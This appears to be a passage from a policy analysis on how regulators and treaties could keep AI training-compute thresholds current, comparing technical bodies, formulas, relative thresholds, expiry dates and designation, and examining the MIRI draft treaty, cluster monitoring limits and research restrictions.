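The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) records that all 27 EU countries told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted controls on additional items. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* shows that the Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and that the list appeared in the EU's official journal on 14 November. It took effect the next day, 176 days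 after the countries notified the Commission.

The Commission makes these updates yearly. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the latest update, announced in September 2026, adds some advanced computing chips and again includes items that Wassenaar's members had not formally agreed on. This routine works partly because governments have resolved their political disagreements beforehand. The Commission has no such agreement on whether to raise or lower its AI threshold.

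Parallel controls do not bind Russia or any other country that chooses not to adopt them, and companies have to follow several sets of rules. SIPRI also warns that acting outside the groups disrupts the shared work of assessing technologies, especially when the United States and China use export controls as bargaining tools in trade disputes.

The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological exports, does not include Russia. Forty-two countries and the EU attended its fortieth anniversary meeting (Australia Group, 2025). The group responded to the Salisbury attack by adding some ingredients of Novichok agents to its list, so members require licences to export them. This makes the ingredients harder to buy abroad, which the Convention's ban on the finished weapons does not do by itself.

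The Australia Group's list also remained incomplete. Koblentz and Costanzi warned in *Controlling Novichok Nerve Agents after the Skripal and Navalny Incidents* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) that a country seeking Novichok agents could exploit the gaps, and they urged the group to list ingredients by family. Russia could not have vetoed such a change, so Russian opposition cannot be the only reason that lists stay incomplete.

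### Who decides, and how fast

| Route | Who decides | Are objectors bound? | Time taken | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Members, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Yes | About 8 months from adoption | Stricter |
| Kigali Amendment | Members, then each country by ratifying | No | 26 months from adoption, nearly 10 years from proposal | Stricter |
| UN drug conventions | Commission on Narcotic Drugs | Yes, with limited exceptions under the 1971 treaty | Up to 180 days from notice of the decision | Mostly additions |
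| US temporary drug listing | DEA | Yes, within the United States | 39 days for the fentanyl class | Stricter |
| US permanent fentanyl listing | Congress and the President | Yes, within the United States | Nearly 7½ years after the temporary order | Stricter |
| US computer limits | President | Yes, American exporters | About 5 months from industry's request in 2001 | Looser |
| Wassenaar list | All 42 members, by consensus | Any member can block a change | Up to 3 years for a new technology | Both |
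| EU dual-use list | Commission, after governments agree | Yes, within the EU | 176 days in 2025 | Mostly additions |

In the faster cases, the people deciding already had the power to change the list, no single country could veto the result once the procedure had begun, and nobody had to wait for countries to ratify it. The EU's yearly updates and the Montreal Protocol's regular assessments also give officials a reason to review the rules when there is no crisis. The slowest changes needed ratification, unanimity among dozens of governments or a new act of Congress.

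Speed also depended on whether somebody pushed for the change. American computer companies pressed for higher limits because they had a direct interest in them, but nobody had a comparable commercial reason to ask for lower ones. A fast procedure can therefore produce frequent revisions that all favour the best-organised group.

Four regimes are too few to prove that any of these features made revision fast, especially since their problems differ so much. It is more informative to compare two routes within the same regime, such as the adjustments and the amendment that the Montreal Protocol's members adopted together in 1997. Even then, harder subjects may end up on the slower route. Countries would probably have spent years bargaining over HFCs under any procedure, because so many refrigerators and air conditioners depended on them.

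## Which updating rules could keep an AI threshold current?

A good updating rule has to allow quick changes to the threshold after an unexpected advance, and has to keep working when a powerful company or government wants to keep the old one. Hardly any rule does both. A technical body with emergency powers can respond the day it learns of a breakthrough, but a powerful government can often reverse its decision. An automatic formula is much harder to block, but it cannot respond to anything its designers did not expect. The best arrangement is probably a formula that lowers the threshold on a schedule, plus a technical body that can lower it further. Even that may work for only a few years, because a threshold that keeps falling eventually covers computers that nobody can monitor.

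### Five ways to update a threshold

The most familiar design gives a technical body the power to change the number. Lawmakers could let it move the number within a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and keep larger changes for themselves. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes how American law could speed up the change itself. Congress could let an agency issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites public comment afterwards. It could also set a fixed interval for reviews, since a survey found that federal agencies were more likely to review a rule when the law specified how often. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a state body update the thresholds, but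 the governor vetoed it. The later SB 53 only requires a department to give advice.

A formula lowers the threshold without anybody having to decide. If T0 is the starting threshold and h is the yearly efficiency gain that lawmakers assume, the threshold after t years is

T(t) = T0 × h^(−t)

With h = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Ansari points out that the EU AI Act has no such formula. Pistillo and colleagues compare the idea to adjusting a sum of money for inflation. A law could set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level compute, and the actual number would fall as methods improved. But experts have not agreed on how to calculate the adjustment, because it depends on which performance test they choose.

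Lawmakers can get h badly wrong and still gain something. If the true yearly gain is g and g is larger than h, a safety margin of m lasts for

t = ln m / ln(g/h)

With g = 10 and h = 3, a tenfold margin lasts about 23 months, instead of 12 months if the threshold never moves. If h is too high, the threshold falls too fast and covers more and more harmless models. Heim and Koessler add that the true efficiency gain is an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at defending itself against models of a given ability.

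A relative threshold follows the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. This keeps the number of models covered manageable, at about 15 new ones a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast (with a 90% interval from 6 to 35). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, intends the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems at the frontier, and a relative threshold would do this automatically. Training compute for the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and a relative threshold would grow at the same rate. If one country used a relative threshold and another used a formula with h = 3, both starting at 10^25 FLOP, after two years the first threshold would be about 2 × 10^26 and the second about 10^24, roughly 180 times lower.

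A threshold can also expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This forces a decision, but the effect depends on what happens if there is no agreement. Opponents of regulation need only wait if the whole rule lapses. If a much lower threshold takes over instead, the companies it would burden have a strong reason to help agree on a new one. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee a lasting decision. Congress, for example, extended the temporary American ban on fentanyl-related substances several times.

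The last design keeps the threshold fixed. The law also defines dangerous models in general terms and lets a regulator designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. This limits the harm from an outdated threshold.

### What the published proposals specify

The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

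| Limit | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger modifications of existing models |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring of larger runs |
| Unmonitored cluster | 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent | Requires owners to keep larger clusters in monitored facilities |

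When MIRI published the draft, the Strict Threshold was already below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly to allow for better training methods.

Under the draft, a technical body headed by a Director-General would administer the limits. It would answer to an Executive Council (unrelated to the OPCW's) on which only the United States and China would sit at first. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored range to find out whether the limits needed changing.

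Developers working in that range could use only techniques on an approved list. They would need permission before using a new method on a large scale, so regulators would not have to discover it afterwards. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could use any method that the treaty's separate limits on research allowed.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a threshold, for example 10^25 FLOP. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the number, and regulators would have the power to act quickly. The panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, for example, the panel could cut the threshold by the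 same factor of 2.5. The advantage is that the panel would measure the efficiency gain instead of assuming it. But the paper leaves open which tests to use, and recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* builds on the MIRI draft. It says the threshold must come down once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model without reaching it, but gives no timetable or formula. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return beforehand, and so wants governments to start preparing now by tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor what the chips are doing. These measures would make any threshold easier to enforce, whichever rule governments used to update it.

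### A sudden tenfold gain

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and training a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^25. If someone then publishes a method that makes training ten times as efficient, the same ability takes only 3 × 10^24, and the threshold would have to fall to 10^24 to restore the old safety margin. A tenfold jump is only somewhat larger than the biggest single advance in recent years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year.

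A technical body with emergency powers could update the threshold on the day it recognised the problem. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would keep the method out of larger training runs in the meantime. The European Commission would probably need several months to adopt a delegated act.

A formula with h = 3 would keep pace with ordinary progress of threefold a year but would never make up for the jump, so the threshold would stay 3.3 times higher than the compute needed for the ability. Officials could re-estimate h from new data, but a long-term average responds slowly. In ten years of data, one exceptional year would raise the average gain only from 3 to about 3.8. If ordinary progress then continued at threefold, the threshold would take about five years to catch up.

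A threshold set relative to the largest known run could rise while the compute needed for the dangerous ability fell. If the largest known run grew 4.5-fold over the next year, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25, while ordinary progress cut the compute needed for the ability to 10^24. A threshold that expired every two years could stay at 10^25 for almost two years if the breakthrough came just after a renewal.

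A regulator that could designate individual models could act as soon as someone found a dangerous one. But it would have to find and test each one, and once the method for building such a model was public, many developers could use it within months.

### A powerful government objects

Suppose the technical body has lowered the threshold to 10^24, and a government objects because its companies want to use the new method. Under the MIRI procedure, the old threshold would return on day 31 unless both the United States and China had approved the new one. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips could then train the dangerous model in about three and a half days. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency order again. It also gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but does not make clear whether a member could use it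 before the 30 days were up.

A two-thirds majority vote, which the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol both allow, would let the other members overrule a single objector. But outvoting the United States or China might drive that country out of the agreement. The two countries are home to most leading AI developers, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement would work without both.

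A formula does much better in this case. Once governments have agreed to it, the threshold falls every year without another vote, and the objector has to persuade the others to stop it. A government could still dispute the estimate of h, but lawmakers can prevent this by fixing h in the text. It could also leave the agreement, but the MIRI draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and either give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

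With a relative threshold, an objecting country would not need a veto, because one of its companies could raise the threshold for everybody by training a single very large model. If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, Grok 3 alone would put it at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the strongest Claude models of 2026 may have been trained with less than that.

If a number expires, the objector can refuse to renew it, but whether refusing helps the objector depends on what replaces the number. With designation, a regulator can act against a foreign government's wishes if the developer wants to sell the model in the regulator's country, but it has little power over a model that stays abroad.

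| Design | After a sudden tenfold gain | If a powerful government objects |
|---|---|---|
| Technical body with a 30-day emergency power | Falls to 10^24 on the day the body acts | Returns to 10^25 on day 31 |
| Formula with h = 3 | Stays 3.3 times too high | Keeps falling on schedule |
| A tenth of the largest run | Rises to 4.5 × 10^25 within a year | Rises further if the objector's companies train larger models |
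| Expiry every two years | Stays at 10^25 for up to two years | Lapses or gives way to a fallback number |
| Designation | Stays at 10^25 while the regulator designates models one by one | Works mainly where the developer wants to do business |

The technical body works best in the first case and the formula in the second, so a treaty could use both. The treaty could also reverse the 30-day rule, so that an emergency cut stayed in force unless both the United States and China voted to cancel it. A single government could then no longer restore the old number by withholding its approval. Governments would be harder to persuade to accept this version, but it would give the emergency power a lasting effect.

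### Who gains from delay

If the threshold needs to fall, delay helps developers, because the old threshold permits more every month. A government that wants looser rules can get them by preventing a decision, without winning an argument about the right number.

If the threshold needs to rise, delay hurts companies, because a growing number of them must meet duties meant for a few. They have a reason to press for change, as American computer makers did when export limits covered ordinary machines. People who want more oversight benefit from the delay, and a veto helps them because it can block the increase.

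Lawmakers should therefore decide whether they worry more about a threshold that stays too high or one that stays too low before they choose a procedure. If the threshold has to fall, it needs a default that lowers it without a vote. Raising it can more safely depend on a decision, since well-organised companies will ask for the increase.

### Planning, consent and capture

Frequent changes would make large training runs harder to plan, but this objection applies mainly to emergency powers. A formula is fairly easy to plan around, because anyone can calculate that with h = 3 a threshold of 10^25 will be 1.9 × 10^24 in 18 months. Frequent reviews need not lead to frequent changes. Regulators could also exempt runs that had already begun, although developers might then rush to start before a cut. A mistaken cut harms a developer much less if crossing the threshold triggers notification and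 testing, as in Europe, than if it triggers a ban, as in the MIRI draft.

Governments also resist being bound by changes they have not approved. They have accepted such changes for chemicals and ozone limits by agreeing to the procedure in advance, but the MIRI draft would require considerably more of them. Members other than the United States and China could not vote on changes or block them. They could only send recommendations, which the council would not have to adopt. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act more quickly and could admit other countries later. Joining would also give a country access to AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. This might persuade a country that needs chips, but one with a growing AI industry of its own would probably demand a seat on the council first.

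A technical body may also come under the influence of those it regulates, because many of the best experts it needs work for AI companies. In the MIRI draft, governments would be a more obvious source of pressure. The council appoints the Director-General by consensus for four years, renewable once. Either the United States or China could therefore block a second term, which gives the Director-General a reason not to offend them. A single, longer term would help. So would publishing the test results behind each decision, and checking past thresholds against what regulators later learned, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend. If the mistakes kept favouring the same companies or governments, outsiders would have evidence of bias. A formula is less exposed to such pressure once it is law, but companies would lobby hard over the choice of h.

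### When the threshold reaches ordinary computers

Regulators can enforce a threshold only if they can find the computers capable of crossing it. Scher and colleagues set their cluster limit at 16 H100 chips partly for this reason. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Assuming fairly optimistic chip performance, someone secretly using a permitted cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

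Better methods shorten that time. The table assumes that the threshold starts at 10^24 and falls each year by the true efficiency gain.

| Years | Threshold at g = 3 | Time for 16 H100s | Threshold at g = 10 | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 10^23 | 73 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 10^21 | 18 hours |

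Governments could keep the time at two years by shrinking the permitted cluster. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years at g = 3, or about 14 months at g = 10. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but they already expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their timetable allows two years to register clusters of 16 chips and lists "Never" for single chips. A falling limit stops being enforceable somewhere between those sizes. If it fell further, regulators would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

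The limit may be further away than the table suggests, because efficiency gains seem to be smaller in small training runs. But it could also be closer if developers learn to train one model across many small clusters connected by the internet. Barnett suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but expects that a capable adversary might evade such checks. Faster chips add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments must either monitor a large amount of computing power from the start or keep expanding what they monitor.

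New monitoring technology could help, but it may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Even if the whole process took only five and a half years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 400-fold in that time at g = 3.

Lowering the threshold also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone. Regulators would then have to monitor how people use models. Ansari warns that a rule based on the computation a powerful model uses to answer would go out of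 date in the same way, because running a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time.

### Limiting the research

Governments could try to slow the efficiency gains so that the threshold would not have to fall as fast. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. Members would have to ban the most sensitive research, along with funding, publishing or teaching it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

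Restricting this research would also hold back useful AI, because methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train usually make useful ones cheaper too. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it is unavoidable here because AI could keep improving through better methods if only compute were limited.

It would also be hard to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme but could easily miss a few people trying a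 new approach on ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, and that controls on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes this last problem an immediate concern.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that a limit on compute might itself slow algorithmic research, because some innovations take a great deal of computing power to develop. Others need less, so governments could not rely on this effect to stop progress.

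Even incomplete restrictions could be useful. If they reduced the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to threefold, the permitted cluster would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years instead of 14 months. If they reduced the gain to 1.5-fold, the same shrinkage would take nearly seven years.
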